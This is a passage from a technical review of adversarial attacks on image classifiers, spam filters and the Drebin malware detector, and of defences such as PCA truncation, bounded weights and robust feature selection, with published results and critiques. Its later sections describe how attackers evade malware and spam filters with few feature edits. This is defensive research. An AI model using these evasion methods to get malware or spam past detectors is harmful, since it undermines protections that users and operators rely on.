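Their main network had two hidden layers of 100 units each and classified MNIST digits. The table shows the results of the Fast Gradient attack. The last two rows combine clean accuracy with the attack success rate.

| | No defence | PCA, k = 40 | Anti-whitening, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.47% | 96.71% | 97.32% |
| Attack success, ε = 1.0 | 41.42% | 16.7% | 17.06% |
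| Attack success, ε = 1.5 | 72.42% | 39.19% | 34.42% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 1.0 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 1.5 | 26.9% | 58.8% | 63.8% |

Both transformations helped a lot against this attack. They worked equally well at the smaller budget, and anti-whitening was 5 points ahead at the larger one. Anti-whitening also lowered clean accuracy by only 0.15 points, compared with 0.76 for truncation. With c = 1 and c = 3, the drops were 0.02 and 0.64 points.

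Differences this small may not mean much. Elsewhere, the paper reports a clean accuracy of 97.71% for the undefended network, 0.24 points higher than in the table. If the two figures come from separate training runs, chance can shift accuracy by more than anti-whitening with c = 2 did.

The comparison also depends on k. Truncation to k = 60 components gave a clean accuracy of 97.38%, about the same as anti-whitening with c = 2. A fair test would compare robustness at those two settings. Anti-whitening might do better there than the table suggests, because truncation usually protects less when it keeps more components.

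The explanation for linear SVMs depends on a penalty on large weights. Anti-whitening shrinks low-variance components, so an SVM would need larger weights to rely on them as much, and the penalty discourages this. Bhagoji and colleagues say that the usual penalty does not have the same effect in a network, but they don't test this. Slow learning could instead explain why anti-whitening affects networks. With c = 2, a component that had a variance of 0.01 reaches the network with a variance of 0.000001, and gradient descent learns very slowly from inputs that barely vary. The network would then ignore such components almost as completely as if the defender had dropped them.

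### Results under a stronger attack

Bhagoji and colleagues repeated the test of truncation with the Carlini–Wagner attack:

| Budget | Attack | Success, no defence | Success, PCA with k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Fast Gradient | 41.42% | 16.7% |
| 1.0 | Carlini–Wagner | about 65% | 29.5% |
| 1.5 | Fast Gradient | 72.42% | 39.19% |
| 1.5 | Carlini–Wagner | about 90% | 63.8% |

Truncation still helped, raising the budget needed to fool the network on 90% of digits from 1.5 to 2.16, an increase of 44%. But the one-step attack had made the defended network look much safer than it was. At a budget of 1.5, the network's robust accuracy was 35%, not the 59% measured with the one-step attack.

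Anti-whitening was not tested against the stronger attack. Under the weaker attack, it leads truncation by 5 points, but that attack overstated truncation's robust accuracy by 24 points, so nobody knows which of the two protects this network better.

Truncation to 40 components lowered the success rate of the one-step ℓ∞ attack from 41.64% to 10.14% at a budget of 0.05, and from 91.59% to 48.92% at 0.11. The budget needed for 60% success rose 2.2-fold, compared with 1.5-fold for the one-step ℓ2 attack. The defender retrains the network after truncation, which changes all of its weights, so these results don't contradict the fact that deleting components from a fixed weight vector can help an ℓ∞ attacker.

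Bhagoji and colleagues also used attacks built for this network against a larger one with three hidden layers of 200 units. At a budget of 1.5, truncation cut the attacks' success rate from 51.2% to 13.2%. The attacker knew neither the larger network nor the defence, so this drop is weak evidence of how far truncation moved the boundary.

The defence helped a *convolutional network*, the standard type for images at the time, much less. It slides small filters across the picture, so it uses the arrangement of neighbouring pixels. Bhagoji and colleagues tested one with four convolutional layers and a clean accuracy of 98.91%, and reported only a marginal improvement from PCA. They suspect that PCA removes local information that the filters need. They acknowledge that this keeps the defence from reaching the best accuracy on images, since the best classifiers for MNIST are convolutional.

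### Carlini and Wagner's re-test

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence with the same type of network and trained 26 versions, which kept between 9 and 784 components. All versions with more than 25 components had at least 97% clean accuracy. They attacked each version with full knowledge of the defence and measured the average ℓ2 change needed to produce a chosen wrong label.

The version with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring nearly three times as large a change as the version with all 784. This improvement is bigger than the one Bhagoji and colleagues found, but the two results aren't directly comparable because they kept 40 components, counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker, and compared the budgets at a fixed success rate.

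However, an ordinary undefended convolutional network was more robust than the best of the 26 versions, and its clean accuracy was 99.5%. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the defence is not secure against informed attackers.

They also tested whether the fully connected architecture was the cause. They projected each image onto its leading components, reconstructed the image, and trained a convolutional network on the reconstructions. With at least 25 components, the network had 99% clean accuracy but was no more robust than one trained on the original images.

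This second experiment is more informative for a linear defence. The projection prevented the attacker from using the discarded components, but the attacker did not need a larger change. As with linear classifiers, blocking directions helps only if retraining also moves the boundary away from the inputs. Retraining did this for the fully connected network but not for the convolutional one.

The re-test can be read as supporting the defence or refuting it. Critics with a strong attack confirmed that truncation makes a fully connected network considerably harder to fool. But for robust digit classification, a defender would do better to use a convolutional network without PCA. That option exists only for data with a spatial layout, such as images, and not for features such as word counts or summary statistics.

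Carlini and Wagner did not re-test linear classifiers. Their objection to weak attacks does not apply to the informed SVM results, because those attacks were optimal apart from how the printed formula treats biases. Their choice of baseline is still relevant, because they compared the defended network with the best simple alternative. For a linear SVM, that alternative is an SVM with a well-chosen penalty.

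### The blank borders of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner also examined a related method from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), which detects adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. The method whitens each image and measures how much its coefficients on the low-variance components vary. These coefficients varied more in adversarial images than in clean ones, so a threshold could separate the two.

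Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference on MNIST and found its cause. The last 74 principal components consist mostly of the blank border pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Attacks usually change those pixels a little, and whitening magnifies any such change enormously.

The signal therefore comes from the blank border around the MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, which have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by changing only the leading components.

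The blank border could also inflate the measured benefit of truncation on MNIST, though probably not by much. Removing the border pixels leaves a penalised SVM unchanged. But in a network trained without a penalty, gradient descent never adjusts the first-layer weights attached to a pixel that is zero in every training image, so they keep their random starting values. An attacker can exploit those weights, and truncation removes them.

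As a rough estimate, if the 74 components that do not vary have weights of average size, removing them shortens the weight vector by a factor of √(710/784), which increases the distance to the boundary by about 5% under ℓ2 and about 10% under ℓ∞. The measured improvements were far larger, so most of them must come from components that do vary. Training a network on the top 710 components would test this.

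MNIST may still make PCA look more effective than it is for other reasons. Its images have many more pixels than they need to represent a digit, and Carlini and Wagner found that most defences that helped somewhat on MNIST helped much less on CIFAR-10. They advise against judging any defence on MNIST alone.

### Detection with the components of a single image

In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2019) avoided the border problem by running PCA on each image separately, with the rows of the image as the data points. An image with 224 rows then has 224 components. They removed components one at a time, starting with the least important, until the network changed its label. They then trained a detector on the number of components left and the network's confidence.

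With three networks and three attacks on ImageNet photographs, the detector was right about 95% of the time when tested on the same network and attack as in training, and about 93% of the time on other combinations.

Gupte and colleagues repeated the experiment with more attacks and called the earlier results "highly optimistic". Their simplest detector was 99% accurate on Carlini–Wagner attacks but only 64% accurate on one-step ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.1, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

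They also tried to recover the correct label by removing components until the label changed and taking that new label. For Carlini–Wagner attacks, this worked on every image with one network and on 83.4% of images with a second. For one-step ℓ∞ attacks, it worked on 28.1% at a budget of 0.03 and 11.1% at 0.1.

Their explanation is that the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so it stops just past the boundary, where the correct class is a close second. Almost any disturbance can then move the image back across the boundary. On the first network, choosing the network's second-ranked label was correct for 96.4% of these images.

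The optimal attack on a linear classifier also stops just past the boundary, so a similar filter would appear to undo it. The classifier still would not be robust, because the attacker could go a little further. Gupte and colleagues suspect that an attacker who knew about their defence could get around it, but they did not test this.

### Later tests of truncation

*PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks* (Al-Najjar and Megyeri, 2022) provides the most favourable later evidence. Al-Najjar and Megyeri trained fully connected networks with zero, one, two or four hidden layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. A network with no hidden layers is a linear classifier, so their study partly re-tests the linear case.

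They compared PCA with a random projection and with a first layer that the network learned itself, both of which compress the image to the same number of values as PCA. The attacker knew the whole system and used 100-step attacks under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. PCA gave better robust accuracy than both alternatives under all three norms. With very few components and no hidden layers, PCA had lower clean accuracy than the learned layer, but the difference disappeared as they added hidden layers.

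Compression alone can't account for the gain, because the random projection compressed the images just as much. The learned layer could have computed the same transformation as PCA but did not, which supports Bhagoji and colleagues' claim that nothing in ordinary training favours a robust first layer. But Al-Najjar and Megyeri don't report varying a penalty on the weights, so we can't tell from their results whether regularisation would have worked as well.

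They also combined PCA with adversarial training under ℓ∞. PCA then improved robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but made little difference against ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training may therefore make PCA redundant against the attack the defender expects. Bhagoji and colleagues, however, found that periodically adding attacked examples to the training data hardly helped a linear SVM. They did not try minimising the exact worst-case loss, which is possible for linear classifiers.

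Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, found that PCA significantly lowered both clean and robust accuracy in an unusual type of network, in which a purely linear part decides which units are active. They put a PCA layer in front of the network and trained it on attacked images from the same two datasets. Accuracy fell even though they widened the other layers to make up for the smaller input.

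Their ℓ∞ budget was 0.3, three times that of Al-Najjar and Megyeri, and they used a different architecture, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Rao and colleagues argue that PCA conflicts with adversarial training because PCA minimises the distance from the data to a flat surface, while adversarial training increases it. But PCA's surface is the space spanned by the retained components, whereas robustness depends on the distance to the classifier's boundary.

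The 2025 experiments by Steunou and colleagues can't show whether ordinary PCA protects a network, because they compared it only with sparse PCA and not with an undefended network.

*The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness* (Alemany and Pissinou, 2020) tested PCA on data other than images: body-sensor readings, with 22 features, from one person doing 12 activities. The classifier was a recurrent network, a type designed for sequences. The attacker was informed, and the ℓ∞ norm limited its changes to the data.

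| Components kept | Clean accuracy | Budget for 30% attack success | Change in robustness at ε = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PCA | 97.93% | 0.51 | – |
| 18 | 98.80% | 0.76 | −43.90% |
| 11 | 96.71% | 0.40 | +24.39% |
| 6 | 95.00% | 0.34 | −60.98% |

The two measures of robustness give conflicting results for 18 and 11 components. Keeping 18 looks best when measured by the budget the attack needs to succeed 30% of the time, but worse than no defence when measured by the attack's success rate at a budget of 0.80. Keeping 11 gives the opposite result. The percentages in the last column are all multiples of 1/41, so the attack probably succeeded 41% of the time without PCA, and 59%, 31% and 66% of the time with 18, 11 and 6 components. Keeping only 6 components made the network easier to attack by either measure.

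Alemany and Pissinou conclude that PCA helps only when k is close to the data's *intrinsic dimension*, the smallest number of values that can describe the data well. They estimate it at 9 to 11 here, partly by counting how many features hold at least 90% of the variance. They tested three values of k on one person's data, which is weak evidence for such a rule. A similar count also doesn't find the most robust setting on MNIST, where Al-Najjar and Megyeri needed 53 components for 90% of the variance, about twice the 25 in Carlini and Wagner's most robust version.

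## Evidence from spam and malware filters

Attacks on spam and malware filters consist of separate edits, some of which are impossible. A spammer can't add a fraction of a word to an email, and a malware author can't delete code that the app needs to run, whereas an attacker can slightly change every pixel of a digit image. The number of edits therefore reflects the attacker's effort better than the ℓ2 distances used in most tests of PCA. Heavy changes can also turn a 7 into a real 9, but malware remains malware however heavily its author disguises it.

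### Counting edits

Many spam filters record each word as 1 if it occurs in a message and 0 if it doesn't. Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones, does the same with an app's properties, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. A linear SVM then classifies the app. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and colleagues attacked Drebin and proposed a version that is harder to evade.

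Switching one such feature on or off changes the score by the size of its weight. As in the ℓ1 formula, the number of edits needed is at least the score divided by the largest absolute weight. If no weight exceeds 0.5, an app with a score of 3 needs at least six edits. If a few weights reach 2.5, two edits may be enough, even if the other weights are small.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assign a cost to changing each feature, so removing the product's name from a spam message can have a higher cost than removing an ordinary word. The attacker then looks for the edits that lower the filter's score most per unit of cost.

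Some edits would break the program. An Android app can request extra permissions without harm, but it stops working properly if it no longer requests one it needs. The app's author can add code that never runs, or hide a web address by encrypting it. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020; first appeared in 2016) studied PDF files, where attackers can also add features but not safely remove them.

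An attacker cannot evade a linear filter that has no negative weights just by adding features to a file. However, such a filter would have to ignore all evidence that a file is harmless, which would probably make it less accurate.

### Finding cheap evasions by trial and error

Lowd and Meek asked how many words a spammer who doesn't know the filter's weights has to change to get a message through. Their attacker sends test messages and sees which ones the filter blocks. The search starts from a legitimate email that gets through and treats it as the spam message with many words changed. It undoes the changes one at a time whenever the result still gets through, then looks for pairs of changes that a single different change could replace. Lowd and Meek prove that if all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the smallest possible number of changes.

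They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled, using almost 290,000 features. One was a naive Bayes filter, which sets each word's weight separately from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy filter, better known as logistic regression, which fits all the weights together. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and each of three word lists.

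| Words the attacker may change | Naive Bayes: median changes | Maximum entropy: median changes | Naive Bayes: median test messages | Maximum entropy: median test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 10 | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | 34 | 12 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 31 | 12 | 23,000 | 9,000 |

Evading the maximum entropy filter took less than half as many changes as evading the naive Bayes filter. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the maximum entropy filter having more very large weights. They don't report how much spam each filter caught, so it is unclear whether its smaller weights made naive Bayes less accurate.

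The medians also leave out runs in which the attacker never found a pair of messages to start from. This happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy, so the maximum entropy filter was somewhat harder to evade than the table suggests.

Hiding the classifier's weights from the attacker gave little protection. The attacker needed at most 17% more changes than someone who knew the weights in more than half of the runs, and at most 50% more in the rest. The main obstacle was the number of test messages required, which a shorter word list reduced by a factor of more than ten.

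### Training against deleted words

A defender can prepare for such edits during training. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, train a linear classifier on the assumption that an opponent will delete the K most helpful features from every example. For example i, let sᵢ be the sum of the K largest products yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ. The training loss is then

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + sᵢ),

plus the usual penalty on squared weights. Suppose two spam messages both score 3.5, one from products of 2.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and the other from four products of 0.875. With K = 1, training treats the first as if it scored 1.5 and the second as if it scored 2.625. It therefore favours weights that spread the evidence over several words. At test time the classifier is an ordinary weighted sum, unlike the truncated sums that defend against ℓ0 attacks.

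Globerson and Roweis tested the method on two sets of about 5,000 emails each, one with 57 features and the other with 185. They trained on only 50 emails at a time. On the first set, their classifier made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even when they deleted no features, perhaps because the SVM overfitted such a small sample. On the second, it did better than the SVM when they deleted up to 20 features. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than always predicting the more common class.

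This experiment has a stronger baseline than the PCA studies. Globerson and Roweis tuned both methods on separate examples with features deleted in the same way as in the test set. The ordinary SVM could therefore use the penalty that best suited the deletions, but it still did worse.

However, the deletions were apparently random, as they were in the same paper's tests on digits. An attacker would choose the most damaging features to delete. If a filter with 57 features depends on one decisive word, deleting five features at random removes that word 9% of the time, while an informed attacker removes it every time. The tests also don't cover a spammer's other option, inserting words typical of legitimate mail.

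### Spreading and bounding the weights

Another approach is to limit the weights directly. Demontis and colleagues trace the idea of spreading weight over many features to a 2010 paper by Biggio, Fumera and Roli and to Kolcz and Teo's *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (2009). One method trains many linear classifiers on random subsets of the examples and features, then averages their weights. Each classifier lacks some of the strongest features, so it puts more weight on the others. The average is still a single linear classifier and takes no longer to run.

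Demontis and colleagues instead trained an SVM with an upper and a lower bound on every weight. This limits the largest absolute weight, which is the dual of the ℓ1 norm, so the regularisation suits an attacker limited in how many edits they can make. They chose the bounds to maximise the detection rate on clean data plus a small reward for robustness, which they measured by simulating informed attacks on validation data.

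The malware experiment used 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. It used only the 10,000 features, out of more than a million, whose frequencies differed most between the two classes. The detectors were trained on 30,000 apps, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless apps, and the experiment was repeated ten times. Without an attack, the averaged classifier detected over 96% of malware, and the ordinary and bounded SVMs detected slightly less.

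An informed attacker needed two edits per app to reduce the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, and 15 to do the same to the bounded SVM. Demontis and colleagues call this about a tenfold improvement, although the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the averaged classifier and 0.5 in the bounded SVM. The number of edits measures robustness better than the largest weight does, because dividing all the weights and the bias by five would shrink the largest weight without changing any label.

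The attack on the ordinary SVM mostly added features that are rare in malware. One was a permission to use stored account credentials, which only 0.05% of malicious apps request. Its absolute weight was 18 times the average across the 10,000 features. The attack on the bounded SVM mostly removed features that are common in malware. The one it changed most often was a call that looks up the phone's network operator, which occurs in 46% of malicious apps and has only four times the average weight.

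This resembles the MNIST result that an SVM can put large weights on directions that barely vary. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Demontis and colleagues don't report how common these features are in harmless apps. A feature that is rare in malware may still vary a lot across all apps, and a defence based on variance would then keep it.

It is also unclear how much of the gain ordinary regularisation could have provided. The researchers used the same penalty strength for all the SVMs, after finding that it hardly affected accuracy unless the penalty was very weak. A stronger penalty on squared weights might therefore have made the ordinary SVM harder to evade with little loss of accuracy, but they don't report testing this. In theory, the bound should work better, because squared weights are the wrong quantity to penalise when the attacker's effort depends on the number of edits,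 but the size of the advantage can't be predicted from the theory.

### Even weights are not always safer

Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how even a linear spam filter's weights are and the average number of words a spammer would have to change to evade it, which is reason to doubt that evenness itself protects a filter. They trained 200 filters on 200 emails each and measured evenness on a scale from 0, when only one weight differs from zero, to 1, when all weights have the same absolute value.

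Zhang and colleagues suggest that the measure fails because it ignores the data. Two filters with identical weights are equally even, but spam exceeds a higher threshold by less and so takes fewer edits to disguise. The test may also have missed a real relationship, because filters trained in the same way may differ too little in evenness to reveal one. The two results are compatible, because the bounded SVM had much more even weights than the ordinary one and its designers chose the bounds by simulating attacks. A defender should still measure the number of edits directly, which is easy for a linear filter.

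### Removing features can help the attacker

Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, argue that dropping features gives attackers more ways to evade a filter. Suppose a filter's vocabulary includes "cash" but not "money". A spammer who replaces "cash" with "money" gives up almost nothing and removes evidence the filter would have used. Misspellings such as "claerance" work the same way. The usual count of changed features overstates how much the spammer gives up through these edits, since they preserve the message's meaning.

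Researchers tested four types of classifier, including linear SVMs and naive Bayes, on two collections of emails and a set of internet advertisements. For the Enron emails, they kept between 5 and 1,000 of 3,000 features, choosing those whose frequencies differed most between spam and legitimate mail. Achieving the lowest error usually took more features when spammers tried to evade the filter than when they didn't. Errors could rise further when spammers substituted words, especially if each word had many possible replacements.

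At first sight this contradicts the experiments in which PCA truncation made an SVM harder to evade. But whether removing a feature helps depends on how much weight it has, how much evidence it contributes and what the attacker pays for. Take a message that contains six typical spam words, and three filters that all give it a score of 3.5:

- Filter A gives each of the six words a weight of 1 and has a bias of −2.5. It also gives a weight of −4 to a rare word that the message doesn't contain.
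- Filter B is the same but ignores the rare word.
- Filter C uses only two of the six spam words, with a weight of 3 each, and has the same bias.

The table shows how hard each filter is to evade. The last two columns treat the features as continuous, like pixels.

| Filter | Words to change | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: six words and the rare word | 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| B: six words | 4 | 1.43 | 0.58 |
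| C: two words | 2 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Dropping the rare word makes evasion harder by every measure, because the word had a large weight and contributed nothing to this message's score. Dropping four of the useful words halves the number of edits needed for evasion and shortens the ℓ2 distance by 42%, but leaves the ℓ∞ distance unchanged.

Li and Vorobeychik are therefore right when the attacker's effort is measured by the number of edits and the discarded words carry evidence. Four of the six spam words may be redundant on clean mail, but each gives the spammer another word to change. Their case is stronger when the spammer can easily substitute other words. Bhagoji and colleagues are right when effort is measured by ℓ2 distance and the discarded directions have large weights but differ little between the classes. Their MNIST results fit that description, since dropping most of the components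 reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

PCA truncation also differs from selecting words because a classifier that uses two principal components can put weight on every word in them, while one that uses two words can put weight only on those two. If the components combine many words fairly evenly, truncation could lower the largest weight and so protect against an attacker who tries to make as few edits as possible. If they depend mainly on a few words, truncation could raise that weight and make evasion easier. The experiments by Lowd and Meek, Zhang and colleagues, Li and Vorobeychik, and Demontis and colleagues don't include PCA, so they don't show which happens with real messages.

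### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary feature selection can weaken a filter, and their reply is to change how the defender selects. Their method chooses the set of features that maximises

accuracy on clean data + λ × average number of edits needed to evade,

where λ here sets how much robustness counts. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises this total most. Every candidate set requires training a new classifier and simulating attacks on it. Choosing 100 words out of 500 means evaluating about 45,000 sets, so the method suits small vocabularies.

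One experiment compared a new feature selection method with ordinary selection, using linear SVMs on the TREC 2007 collection of about 75,000 emails. The vocabulary was first reduced from more than 20,000 words to 500, and each of five runs used 2,500 emails for training and 2,500 for testing. With 1% of legitimate mail blocked, the two methods caught similar amounts of spam without an attack, whether they selected 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. Under attack, the new method caught significantly more at every vocabulary size.

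It also held up better against attackers who didn't know the filter but had trained a substitute on 500 emails of their own. But if those attackers knew which words the filter used, they could evade it almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

The experiment compares two equal-sized selections of words, so it shows a better way to drop words, but not that dropping words is safer than keeping all 500. Zhang and colleagues also chose the SVM's penalty for accuracy on data without attacks, and a penalty chosen for robustness might have narrowed the gap.

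The experiments on PDF files used a non-linear SVM, and their results varied more between runs. Against an informed attacker, only a few differences were statistically significant. The choice of features is still relevant to linear filters. The method mainly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files, because an attacker who can only add keywords cannot reduce their number.

Li and Vorobeychik instead transform the features by merging words that can replace one another into a single feature. If the features are word counts, merging is linear. A row of the matrix B adds up the counts of "cash", "money" and their misspellings, so the effective weights Bᵀu are equal for all of these words, and replacing one with another leaves the score unchanged. Like PCA truncation, merging reduces the number of dimensions, but it discards the directions along which the attacker can easily move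 rather than those with low variance.

The defender has to list the substitutes in advance. On the Enron emails, merging often beat two earlier methods that model the spammer as an opponent in a game, but it did relatively poorly on a second collection, Ling-spam.

Li and Vorobeychik got lower error rates on all three datasets by training a linear classifier to account for each attacker's best response. The training penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which favours using few features. But on Ling-spam the classifier used more features as the attacker could send more test messages, evidently because robustness to these attackers required them.

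That method solves a large optimisation problem and is slow. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018), a later paper, adds a simpler method that works with any classifier. The defender trains a classifier, computes the attacker's best response for every malicious example, adds the altered examples to the training data and retrains, repeating the process until it produces no new examples. This usually takes between 5 and 20 rounds and performs nearly as well as the slower method. Li and Vorobeychik argue that adding attacked examples only once gives little robustness, because the attacker can respond to the new classifier.

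### From feature vectors to working programs

These experiments measure how many features an attacker must change, but not how hard the changes are to make. The main attacks on Drebin switched features on and off in the data. A real attacker has to edit the app, and Demontis and colleagues describe how easily that goes wrong. Adding a system call to code that runs requires memory registers the program isn't using, and Android may close the app if a call receives a value of the wrong type. Making fifteen edits to an app may therefore be much harder than switching fifteen features in the data.

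Real attackers also have options that the experiments leave out. Drebin inspects an app's code without running it, so it can't detect malicious code that the app downloads or decrypts later, and bounding the weights doesn't help with this. Demontis and colleagues tested a commercial tool that disguises parts of an app, and every detector still caught at least 90% of the malware. But the tool is designed to make legitimate apps harder to reverse-engineer, and it hadn't been adapted to evade these detectors.

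Another attacker knew only how often each feature occurs in harmless and malicious apps. This attacker needed more edits than the informed one, but enough edits made the features of malicious apps almost identical to those of harmless ones. No classifier can then separate the two, whatever its weights, so the defender needs features that are harder to change.

Demontis and colleagues split their apps at random, so the training data included apps from the same period as the test data. This also makes the tests easier than deployment in one respect, because a deployed detector has to judge apps written after its training, some of them in response to it.

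The number of edits an attacker needs also depends on the alarm threshold. In the Drebin data, about 4% of apps are malicious. If a detector caught 96% of them and flagged 1% of harmless apps, about 18% of its alarms would be false. If only one app in a thousand were malicious, it would raise about ten false alarms for every malicious app it caught. An operator would probably respond by raising the threshold, which would reduce every malicious app's margin above it. Attackers would then need fewer edits than in these experiments.
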